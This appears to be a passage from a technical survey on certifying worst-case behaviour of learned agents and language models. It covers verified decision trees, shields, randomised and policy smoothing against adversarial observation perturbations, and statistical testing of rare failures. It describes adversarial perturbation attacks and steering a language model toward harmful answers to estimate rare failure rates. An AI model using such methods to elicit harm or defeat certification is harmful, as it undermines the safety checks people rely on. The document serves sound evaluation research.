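| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | It never loses, after a repair |
| Cart and pole | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps, in a linear model |
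| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | No proof reported |

The proof for simplified Pong uses the invariant that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen must return there within a fixed number of steps. The first attempt to prove this failed. The tree had a perfect average score over 50 games, but the verifier found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues fixed this either by adding one node to the tree or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either fix, the proof took less than five seconds.

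The network didn't lose in that situation, so the failure came from the copy. Bastani and colleagues add that they can't know whether the network has other failures. A proof about the tree doesn't guarantee anything about the network, so the owner has to deploy the tree to benefit from the proof.

A proof about a decision tree does not carry over to the original network just because the two agree on most decisions. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) extracts trees that match the original networks 97.9% of the time. If the disagreements were independent, a tree and its network would agree throughout a run of 200 decisions only about 1.4% of the time. In the paper's simulations, the safety of the networks and the verified trees differs by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is useful evidence about the networks, but it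 is not a proof, because simulations only sample the possible runs.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) avoids the copy by training trees directly with reinforcement learning, then uses the verifier's results to improve them. If the verifier finds states that might lead to a failure, the program traces them back to an earlier point in the run and starts half of the new training episodes there. It then verifies the retrained tree and repeats the process.

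One task is to get an underpowered car out of a valley by rocking back and forth. In 53 of 60 runs, the method turned a tree that had failed verification into one that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every allowed starting position. On the cart and pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. None of the trees with nearly perfect returns was proved safe for all 200 steps, and one was proved safe for only 27. Some of these trees may be safe anyway, because the verifier over-estimates the reachable states.

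### Does verifiability make agents less capable?

All these methods could make an agent easier to verify but worse at its job. De Palma's figures support this concern for image classifiers, but the half-cheetah tree lost only about 4% of the network's score, and the smaller trees lost nothing. These trees, however, work from a few meaningful measurements. The Pong tree, for example, reads the positions and velocities of the ball and the paddle, while its teacher played from the screen image. A single pixel means very little, so a tree of threshold questions about pixels would probably either be huge or perform poorly. Even when the inputs are meaningful measurements, VIPER's trees aren't the best possible, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds better trade-offs between size and performance.

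Shields don't restrict the network itself, so any loss in performance comes from the actions they block. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), shields can reduce performance by forcing safe but inferior actions, as the ice did on the grid. But in Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones. Their shields block an action only if it could lead to an unavoidable failure in some environment that fits the model, so an accurate model leaves the network a lot of freedom.

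A learned policy can be useful even when a good model and a verified fallback are available, because the model may cover safety but not the agent's task. For example, the water tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and once open it must stay open for three seconds, so the shield blocks opening it above 93 litres. Shielding the tank takes only a simple model of the water. The agent's task is to save energy, and nobody has modelled how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The agent learned this by trial and error, and it reached the best policy sooner with the shield than without.

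## Can added noise guarantee a minimum reward?

Adding random noise to a network's input is another way to make a minimum reward easier to prove. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so the network can be any size. The guarantee applies to the network with the noise added, and holds only for small changes to what the network observes.

### The certified radius

Randomised smoothing turns a classifier f into a new classifier g. To label an input x, g adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x and returns the label that f is most likely to give the noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation of x shorter than

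R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

changes g's label. Here p_A is the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, A, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up, B. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The length of a perturbation is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If image values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that length can change one value by 0.64 or a hundred values by 0.064 each.

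The proof is easiest with two labels. Suppose we know only that f returns A with probability 0.9 when the noise is centred on x. How low could this probability fall if a perturbation δ moved the centre to x + δ? It falls furthest if f returns A at the points that are relatively more likely under the old centre, and B at the others. This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. For two Gaussians with the same σ, the ratio of the likelihoods depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) = 0.64 from x. Moving the centre towards this boundary lowers the probability of A to

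Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. The result stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is less than 0.64. Any other f with the same p_A does at least as well, so the label is safe whatever f is. The worst f also shows that the radius can't be improved using p_A and p_B alone, because a slightly longer perturbation would change its label.

A similar bound applies to averages. If a network's output always lies between 0 and 1 and averages p under the noise, its average after a perturbation δ is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

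### What is certain and what is estimated

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples. If f gives the label A to 90,300 of 100,000 noisy copies, p_A is at least 0.9 with 99.9% confidence. The remaining 0.1% is the risk that the sample was misleading, not the chance that an attack succeeds. If p_A is at least 0.9, every perturbation within the radius fails, even one chosen by an attacker who knows the network and σ.

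Smoothing avoids the hardness of verification because its guarantee applies to g instead of f and has a small chance of being wrong.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the label A, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and reported that no other certified defence had worked on it at full resolution:

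| Radius | Noise σ | Correct and certified at this radius | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the classifier less accurate. Certifying one image took 110 seconds, while labelling one without a certificate took 0.15 seconds because it needed only 100 noisy copies.

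### An adversary who watches the agent

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to agents that act over many steps. At each step t, an adversary adds a perturbation εₜ to the agent's observation. The agent then adds its own Gaussian noise and passes the result to its policy. The adversary can divide a total budget B between the steps in any way that satisfies

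√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B.

If the adversary had to choose all the perturbations in advance, the classifier proof would apply directly. The observations of the whole run would form one long vector with Gaussian noise, and the adversary would only shift the mean. But a real adversary can watch the agent's first action, which reveals something about the first noise sample, before choosing the second perturbation. It might push the second observation up if the agent went left and down if it went right. The noisy observations then no longer follow a shifted Gaussian, so the classifier proof no longer applies.

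Kumar and colleagues show that an adversary can't lower the worst-case bound by adapting. They first prove that the adversary gains nothing from choosing at random, then work backwards from the end of the run. Once the earlier steps have happened, the remaining budget is fixed, and the worst possible loss depends on how far the adversary moves the centre of the Gaussian, not on the direction. They can therefore replace the last two perturbations with a single one, at the earlier of the two steps, that uses the whole remaining budget. Repeating this moves the entire budget to the first coordinate of the first observation, where it is an ordinary shift of a Gaussian.

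So if the smoothed agent's total reward reaches some threshold with probability p when nobody interferes, it does so with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

against any adversary with budget B. For p = 95%:

| Budget B | Guaranteed probability of reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.5σ | 87% |
| σ | 74% |
| 2σ | 36% |

This means that no attack on any agent and environment with this p can do more damage than spending everything on the first observation does in the worst case. That may not be the best attack on a particular agent.

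Applying the formula to each reward threshold separately gives a lower bound on the expected reward. Suppose an agent scores at least 1 point in 99% of runs, at least 2 in 90% and 3 in 50%. Its average is 0.99 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 2.39. With B = σ, the three probabilities fall to 0.91, 0.61 and 0.16 at worst, so the expected reward is at least 1.68, although a single run can still score 0.

### Certified rewards in four games

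Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on the cart and pole (CartPole), the underpowered car in a valley (Mountain Car) and the Atari games Freeway and Pong. The car had 999 steps to reach its destination, Freeway ran for 250 steps, and Pong ended at the first goal, usually after about 100 steps. For each certificate, they played 10,000 episodes with noise and no attack, and computed a bound with 95% confidence.

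Kumar and colleagues also attacked ordinary agents without noise, using the attack budget only at steps where a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward. In CartPole and one-round Pong, the ordinary agents' average reward under this attack was lower than the minimum guaranteed for the smoothed agents against any attack with the same budget. The smoothed agents did far better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. The researchers can't tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. Smoothed agents are difficult to attack because nobody knows in advance what noise they will draw.

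The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player has scored 21 goals. The certificate has to allow for an environment in which one early perturbation spoils every later reward. In Pong, a lost goal has little effect on the next one, so an adversary has to attack each round separately. If it takes a budget of b to spoil one round, it takes 5b to spoil 25, because the squares of the budgets add up. A useful certificate for a budget of 5b needs about five times as much noise at every step, and the agent can't play well with that much noise. The guarantee therefore works poorly for long tasks made of nearly independent parts, even though each part may be easy to certify.

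### Certifying single actions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, limit the perturbation at each step to a length of ε instead of setting a budget for the whole run. Their agents use a Q-function, a network that estimates the future reward from each action, and take the action with the highest estimate. CROP averages these estimates over noisy copies of the observation. If q₁ and q₂ are the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent's action can't change for any perturbation shorter than

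σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

For σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.5, the radius is 0.026. In Pong, the radius is largest when the ball is flying towards the agent's paddle and smallest after a goal, when no action matters much.

If ε is smaller than the radius at every step, an attack can't change the agent's actions. Otherwise CROP computes which actions the adversary could cause at each step and follows all of them, which produces a tree of possible runs. The lowest total reward in the tree is the guaranteed minimum. The method works in a deterministic environment, for one starting state at a time. Twenty steps with two possible actions each allow about a million runs. CROP skips some branches, but the search still took up to five days. For CartPole and a motorway-driving task, Wu and colleagues cut the runs to ten steps.

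They certified agents from nine training methods. These are some of the guaranteed scores for Freeway over 200 steps:

| Training method | Perturbation per step, ε | Noise σ | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MDP | 0.001 | 0.005 | 3 |
| SA-MDP | 0.001 | much larger | 1 |
| RadialRL | 1.2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| RadialRL | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| RadialRL | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| RadialRL | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0 |

(Both methods train agents to resist perturbations. An ε of 1.2 is enough to change one pixel value across its whole range, but not two.)

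Wu and colleagues also attacked the agents with projected gradient descent. Over a wide range of ε, the reward under attack equaled the guaranteed minimum, so the bound could not have been higher there. In Pong, they could guarantee a score above zero only for small ε and little noise.

Each estimate in the search has a 5% chance of error, and Wu and colleagues put the confidence in the whole result at 0.95ᴺ, where N is the number of states the adversary could attack. That is 60% for N = 10 and less than 1% for N = 100. They expect N to be small in practice. A stricter confidence level for each state would also solve the problem. Lowering the risk of error per state to 0.005% would cover 1,000 states with an overall risk of 5%. With 10,000 samples, this makes the margins of error less than twice as wide.

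CROP also includes a faster method that needs no tree. It adds one noise sample per step, as policy smoothing does, and guarantees that the median reward under attack is at least a low percentile of the rewards without attack. For runs of 500 steps and ε = σ/10, that is the 1.3rd percentile. If ε exceeds about 0.15σ, the percentile is so low that 10,000 runs are too few to estimate it, and the method gives no guarantee.

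The bound from this faster method seems to hold against an adaptive adversary too, although Wu and colleagues warn that the method does not cover one because their proof fixes the noise in advance. Perturbations of length at most ε at each of H steps have a total ℓ2 norm of at most ε√H, and the theorem in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the same formula for an adaptive adversary with that budget.

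### Later work

Later papers refine these bounds but keep the basic approach. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses optimisation to bound the average reward directly, without first bounding the probability of reaching each reward threshold. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) aims to make smoothed agents more robust while also increasing their reward, and proves a reward bound that accounts for the limited number of sampled runs. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) focuses on maximising the certified radius, and its budget still covers the whole episode.

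*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) replaces the average reward with an exponential utility, which can give very bad runs more weight. This is closer to a utility floor, but the certificate still applies only to a smoothed policy whose observations are perturbed by a bounded amount.

### The price of the noise

The proof covers only the agent with added noise, so the owner has to keep the noise in deployment, just as the owner of a decision tree copied from a network has to deploy the tree. The noise may make the agent perform worse, and much of the loss depends on how the agent was trained. In Freeway, the scores of agents with standard training fell rapidly as Wu and colleagues added noise, while agents trained to resist perturbations kept their scores even at σ = 4.

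Policy smoothing adds almost no time per step because it draws only one noise sample, and its 10,000 test episodes are run before deployment. CROP's action certificates require averaging over 10,000 noisy copies at every step, which took between two and nine seconds and is far too slow for a controller that acts 50 times per second.

The noise is also much larger than the perturbations it protects against. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) points out that Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a length of about σ√d, while the certified radius is at most about 4σ. A full-size ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so for σ = 0.5 the noise has a length of about 194 and the largest certified radius is about 2.

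This matters most when an adversary may change every coordinate a little. If each of d values can change by c, the perturbation can have a length of c√d, so a certified radius of R covers changes of only up to R/√d per value, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes. For an ImageNet picture, √d is 388. Covering a change of 2/255 in every value takes a radius of just over 3, and in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, 12% of the test images were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 3. For an agent, d includes the values from every step. A hundred Pong frames of 84 by 84 pixels have 705,600 values, so a total budget of 1 allows a change of about 0.1% in each.

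Using a different type of noise doesn't help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that for a large class of noise distributions, this shrinkage is at least as bad as with Gaussian noise, up to a constant factor.

Extra dimensions do less harm if they repeat information. Cohen and colleagues observe that a larger version of the same picture remains recognisable under more noise. If a picture has four times as many pixels on each side, averaging blocks of 16 pixels reduces the noise by a factor of four. So σ can be four times as large, which cancels the fourfold increase in √d. The problem remains for inputs whose coordinates all carry different information.

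### Changes that are not disturbed observations

All these certificates assume that the environment works as before and only the agent's view of it changes. They don't cover worn tyres, a stronger wind, a motor that responds late or an opponent with a new strategy. In terms of a Markov decision process, the adversary can change what the agent sees in state s, but not the transition probabilities P(s, a, s′) or the rewards. The probability p is also estimated from sampled episodes, so if those episodes come from a simulator that differs from reality, the guarantee applies only to the simulator.

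An agent can be perfectly robust to disturbed observations and still be useless in a changed environment. In a fully deterministic game, it could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore the screen. No change to the screen would affect its score, but it would probably lose as soon as the opponent moved differently. Kumar and colleagues made their Atari games partly random to rule this out.

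Real differences between situations are also often too large for the budget. Suppose a white ball covers four pixels of a black screen. If it moves to four other pixels, eight pixel values change by their full range of 1, which is a perturbation of length 2.8. A certificate with a budget that large would have to hold even when the adversary shows the ball in the wrong place, so the agent would have to play well without knowing where the ball is. No agent can do that for most tasks, so guaranteeing a minimum reward across different situations requires a separate argument for each.

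## What can testing establish about the worst case?

The easiest way to learn how an agent behaves in a situation is to put it there and record its utility. This works for agents of any size and doesn't require access to their weights. A single failed test disproves the claim that the agent's utility never falls below the minimum, but how much a long series of passes proves depends on what the tester knows about the untested situations.

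### One failure among N inputs

Suppose an agent has N possible inputs and fails on one of them. If a tester tries q different inputs at random, the chance of finding the failure is q/N. If each input is a road described by 30 yes-or-no settings, N is about 1.07 billion. A million tests would have a 0.09% chance of finding the failure, and trying every input at one test per second would take 34 years.

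Choosing each test in the light of earlier results doesn't help. As long as every test passes, the results are the same whichever untested input is the bad one, so they give no hint of where to look next. After q passes, the failure could still be at any of the other N − q inputs. To be certain that there is no failure, a black-box tester has to try all N. (The agents in *Pandora's Toolbox*, which differ in only one context, are an example.)

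Common failures are much easier to find than rare ones. If the agent fails on 1% of inputs, 299 random tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

### What a series of passes shows

Let p be the failure probability, the chance that the agent falls below its floor in an environment drawn from some distribution. The chance that it passes n independent tests from that distribution is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the agent passes them all, we can exclude every value of p for which

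(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ,

with confidence 1 − δ. Solving for n gives n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

| Failure probability to exclude | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 688 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 69,075 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 6.9 million |

If an agent fails each independent test with a small probability p, it takes about 3/p tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Raising that confidence takes relatively few extra tests, but detecting a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many.

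These numbers can be too small for a system that many people use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model that answers a million queries a day. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the model produces one harmful answer per day on average. Excluding even that rate would take three million tests without a failure.

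A confidence of 95% means that an agent with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 has at most a 5% chance of passing all 29,956 tests. It doesn't mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of having a failure probability below 1 in 10,000. If a developer tests 14 versions of an agent, all with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one version passes every test is 51%. A developer who keeps retraining until some version passes therefore needs a stricter standard.

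When k of the n tests fail, the Clopper-Pearson interval gives a range for p. Its upper end is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of δ/2:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ/2,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. Its lower end is the value at which k or more failures would have a probability of δ/2 (or zero if k = 0). Ten failures in 10,000 tests give an estimate of 0.1% and a 95% interval from 0.048% to 0.18%. If only the upper end matters, the whole of δ can go there, and for k = 0 this gives the formula for a series of passes.

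The interval is exact in the sense that its confidence is never below the stated level, however small n is.

### A narrow dip

The running example has a utility of 1 for every x up to 0.5. Now add a dip at x = 0.3 with a half-width of 0.000125 and a depth of 0.5, so that the utility falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.5 and rises again. Three more ReLUs are enough to produce it:

−4000·ReLU(x − 0.299875) + 8000·ReLU(x − 0.3) − 4000·ReLU(x − 0.300125).

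The utility is now below the floor of 0.7 wherever x is within 0.00005 of 0.3, an interval that covers 0.0001 of the range. The agent's average utility is still about 1.07. If a tester draws 10,000 values of x uniformly, the chance that they all miss the failure is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

Anyone who can read the weights will find the dip by evaluating the utility at its five creases and the two ends of the range. One crease is at x = 0.3, where the utility is 0.5.

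A trained network is unlikely to have a weight of 4,000, but with more inputs, a failure can be rare without such a large weight. If an agent has 14 inputs between 0 and 1 and fails only when all of them are below 0.5, it fails on 0.006% of the input space.

### Assuming that utility changes slowly

A tester who knows how fast the utility can change needs far fewer tests. In the original example, without the dip, the utility never changes by more than 2 per unit of x. Suppose the tester knows this and tries x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The lowest of the 11 results is 0.8, at x = 0.6. Every x in this range is within 0.05 of a tested value, so its utility is at least 0.8 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.7, which proves the floor for the whole range.

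The agent with the dip would fail only the test at x = 0.3, which happens to be at the bottom of the dip. If the dip were at x = 0.35, the agent would pass all 11 tests and the conclusion would be false, because the utility there changes by 4,000 per unit, more than the assumed limit. If the assumed limit were 4,000, certifying the original example this way would take 20,001 tests.

The tester has to get the limit from somewhere other than the tests, because the steepest change between neighbouring tests doesn't rule out a steeper dip between them. The tester can calculate a limit from the weights, but then the method is no longer a black-box test, and the limit may be too high. Adding up the sizes of the two output weights in the running example gives 6 instead of 2, which raises the number of tests from 11 to 31.

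As with Žikelić and colleagues' grid, the main drawback is that the number of points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the environment is described by d numbers between 0 and 1, and the limit of 2 applies to the largest change in any of them, a grid with the same spacing has 11ᵈ points, which is 121 for two dimensions and about 26 billion for ten.

Arranging the tests better can't avoid this growth. Suppose every test returns 0.8. Each result rules out a utility below 0.7 only in a cube with sides of 0.1 centered on the test point. Covering the space takes at least 10ᵈ such cubes, and in any part left uncovered, the utility could fall below the floor without breaking the limit.

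### Assuming that the agent is rational

Some assumptions about the agent's goals reduce the number of tests much further. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) set out to design a test, like a driving test, that any robot could take. They call a robot ε-aligned if, from every state, its expected return under the tester's reward function is at most ε below the best possible. This is a utility floor that depends on the starting state.

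The test relies on two assumptions. The first is that the robot is rational, meaning it always picks an action that maximises its expected return under its own reward function. The second is that this reward function and the one the robot is tested against are both weighted sums of the same known features of a state, such as the state's colour on a map. The tester then only has to find out about the robot's weights, because they determine what the robot will do in every state.

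If a robot prefers route A to route B, its weights must give a higher total to A's features than to B's, which is one linear inequality. Brown and colleagues list the inequalities that guarantee that every policy the robot might consider best is also best for the tester. They use linear programming to drop the inequalities that follow from the others, and look for questions whose answers would establish the rest.

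In one example, a robot has to reach a green goal on an island. The tester's reward is 50 for the goal, −1 for each white cell of land and −50 for each blue cell of water. The tester only has to ask two questions, whether the robot would rather go to the goal than visit more land and whether it would rather cross land than water. A rational robot that answers both correctly is perfectly aligned in every cell of the map.

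Brown and colleagues also prove that two tests can cover an infinite family of environments that share states and rewards but differ in actions and transition probabilities. Each test is very informative, because the tester can build any environment and see the robot's entire policy in it.

If the tester can only watch the robot's actions, exact verification is impossible even in one environment. The robot may choose at random, so a good action in some state doesn't rule out a bad one the next time the robot is in that state. Brown and colleagues therefore offer only heuristics for this case.

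One version of the test is for testers who can't write down their reward function. In a driving simulator, a program first asked the tester to compare pairs of manoeuvres and then selected a short test from the answers. With a simulated tester, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them had only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's answers, accuracy was 72%.

The two assumptions connect tested situations to untested ones, as the limit of 2 did for the grid. Brown and colleagues consider the shared features the biggest assumption. They argue that the features can be as complicated as necessary, and that a robot can learn to notice when its features fail to explain what a person wants. The assumption of rationality seems at least as doubtful for trained networks. An agent with a narrow dip acts well in almost every state and badly in a few, so it may answer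 every question about its preferences correctly and still fall below the floor.

### Searching for failures

Without such assumptions, a tester can still use tests more efficiently by running them where failures are likely. The simplest method is to search for failures, for instance with projected gradient descent. This can work very well, but in the running example the utility is flat on both sides of the dip, so the gradient there is zero and a search that starts there never moves. Even a successful search shows only that a failure exists and doesn't measure how often it will happen.

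*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), by Uesato and colleagues, was an early attempt to combine searching for a learned agent's failures with estimating their probability. A good agent fails so rarely that there is little data from which to learn where it fails. Uesato and colleagues therefore used the failures of related but less robust agents, which fail more often, to predict where the good agent might fail. They also reused data from training. On a simulated humanoid and a driving task, their method found failures and estimated failure rates orders of magnitude faster than ordinary sampling, in minutes to hours instead of days.

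Importance sampling is a standard way to get an unbiased estimate from a biased choice of tests. The tester draws environments from a density g instead of the original density f, and weights each failure at x by f(x)/g(x).

Suppose someone suspects that the agent in the running example has a problem near x = 0.3. They draw half the tests uniformly from the whole range and half from the interval between 0.29 and 0.31. Tests inside that interval are now 25.5 times as dense as before, so 10,000 tests will hit the dip about 25 times. Each hit counts as 1/25.5 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is close to the true value of 0.0001.

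If the tester had suspected x = 0.6 instead and concentrated on 0.59 to 0.61, only the uniform half of the tests could have found the dip. The chance of missing it would have risen from 0.37 to 0.61. The estimate would still be unbiased, because each failure found in the dip would count double, but most of the time it would be zero. An unbiased estimate can be badly misleading when the tests are concentrated in the wrong place.

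### Rare harmful answers from language models

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the random outputs of language models. They asked five models 313 harmful questions, and another model judged the answers. For each question, the table compares 10,000 random answers with the single answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next word.

| Model | Questions with a harmful single answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
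|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column depends heavily on the judge, because estimating the rate of a very rare failure requires a judge that makes mistakes even less often than the model fails. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave harmful answers would appear to give one to 63% of the questions. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

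To get the estimates from fewer samples, they made an unsafe version of each model. They measured the average difference in the model's activations (the numbers its units output) between unsafe and safe examples, and added a multiple of it to the activations as the model wrote. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write some harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

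With 1,000 samples per question, most of the method's estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison leaves out questions for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answer, so it confirms the method's estimates down to about 1 in 10,000 but not the much smaller ones, some of which are below one in a billion.

### Multilevel splitting

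Multilevel splitting divides one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. Every test gets a score that measures how close it came to failing. If L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_K are increasing scores and L_K means failure, then

P(failure) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ L_K | score ≥ L_K₋₁).

A probability of one in a billion can be split into nine steps, each with a probability of 1/10. The program might start with 1,000 random tests and keep the 100 with the highest scores. It copies these until it has 1,000 again, randomly changes the copies without letting any score fall below the current level, and then repeats the process.

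The method relies on near misses leading to failures. In the running example, the natural score is how low the utility is. The near misses are all around x = 0.6, where the utility falls to 0.8. The copies therefore gather there and never reach the dip at x = 0.3, unless an early test happens to land in it.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) use splitting to estimate how often a small language model outputs a particular rare token (a word or piece of a word) next. Text is hard to change gradually, so they change the activations just before the model's output instead. The score is the target token's lead over the most likely other token. Some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any text. The method also needs a statistical model of which activations are likely, and that model may be wrong for extreme activations.

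### Estimates from a network's activations

Parulekar and Liu used a benchmark from the Alignment Research Center, described in Wu and Hilton (2024), *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. It uses three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text in which each token is independent. For each pairing of model and text, Wu and Hilton chose 256 tokens that the model outputs with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They estimated these probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. Each estimation method was limited to 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

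Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling, with gradients to find inputs that favour the target token. These methods have to find failing inputs, which can be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input with a given output. It's still easy to estimate the probability of that output by treating the hash as random.

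The alternative method splits each of n recorded activation vectors into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then combines every first part with every second part. This gives n² artificial activations, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 runs. The estimate is the share of these activations that would produce the target token.

The extra samples give a reliable estimate only if the two parts are independent. A lack of correlation is not enough, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other in their extremes. Suppose a failure requires both parts to be unusually large, and each is that large in one run out of 1,000. The method estimates a failure probability of one in a million, but the true value is one in 1,000 if the parts are always large together and zero if they never are.

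In the 2024 tests, both kinds of method did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, those tests corrected each method's estimates using the known probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu later compared the same methods with their splitting program. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and Wu and Hilton's activation method tended to overestimate. Splitting was closer to the true probabilities on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

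The best method depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. When the two errors counted about equally, splitting beat the activation method on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the activation method won because it usually overestimated. Underestimates are the dangerous errors in certification, but a tendency to overestimate isn't an upper bound. Parulekar and Liu say their own estimates aren't certified bounds either.

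Even the reference values are uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the estimate of its probability has a relative standard error of about 48%.

Later work at the Alignment Research Center uses no samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts with a bell-curve distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. The method tracks the means, the correlations and some higher-order terms that describe how the activations depart from a bell curve. For networks with 256 units per layer, it estimated the probability that an output exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. The typical error was below 30% for probabilities of around two in a million, whereas that many samples would almost never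 include even one such output.

These networks were untrained and had random weights. A trained network has structure that the calculation doesn't account for, and someone could choose weights specifically to defeat the calculation, as with the dip. The researchers expect that handling either case will require information about how the weights were produced, such as a record of the training, but they leave this as an open problem.

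### Extrapolating from the worst samples

A developer may test a language model on 1,000 queries before release, and users may then send it 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the worst of the 100,000 from the worst of the 1,000. For each test query, they measure the probability q that the model responds with a given harmful output. Even if no test produces the output, these probabilities show how likely it was.

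Jones and colleagues convert each query's probability, q, into a score, −log(−log q). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has q = 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has q = 10⁻⁴, so a tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent. If that pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 will have q = 10⁻² and the worst in 100,000 will have q = 10⁻¹. Some users would then have about a one in ten chance of triggering a behaviour that the developer never saw in testing.

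Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful output as a stand-in for harmful answers in general. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

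This is useful for planning, but it depends on the line staying straight beyond the data. In the running example, the ten lowest of 1,000 uniform tests would almost certainly lie near x = 0.6, so a line through them would give no information about the dip.

### Conformal and scenario bounds

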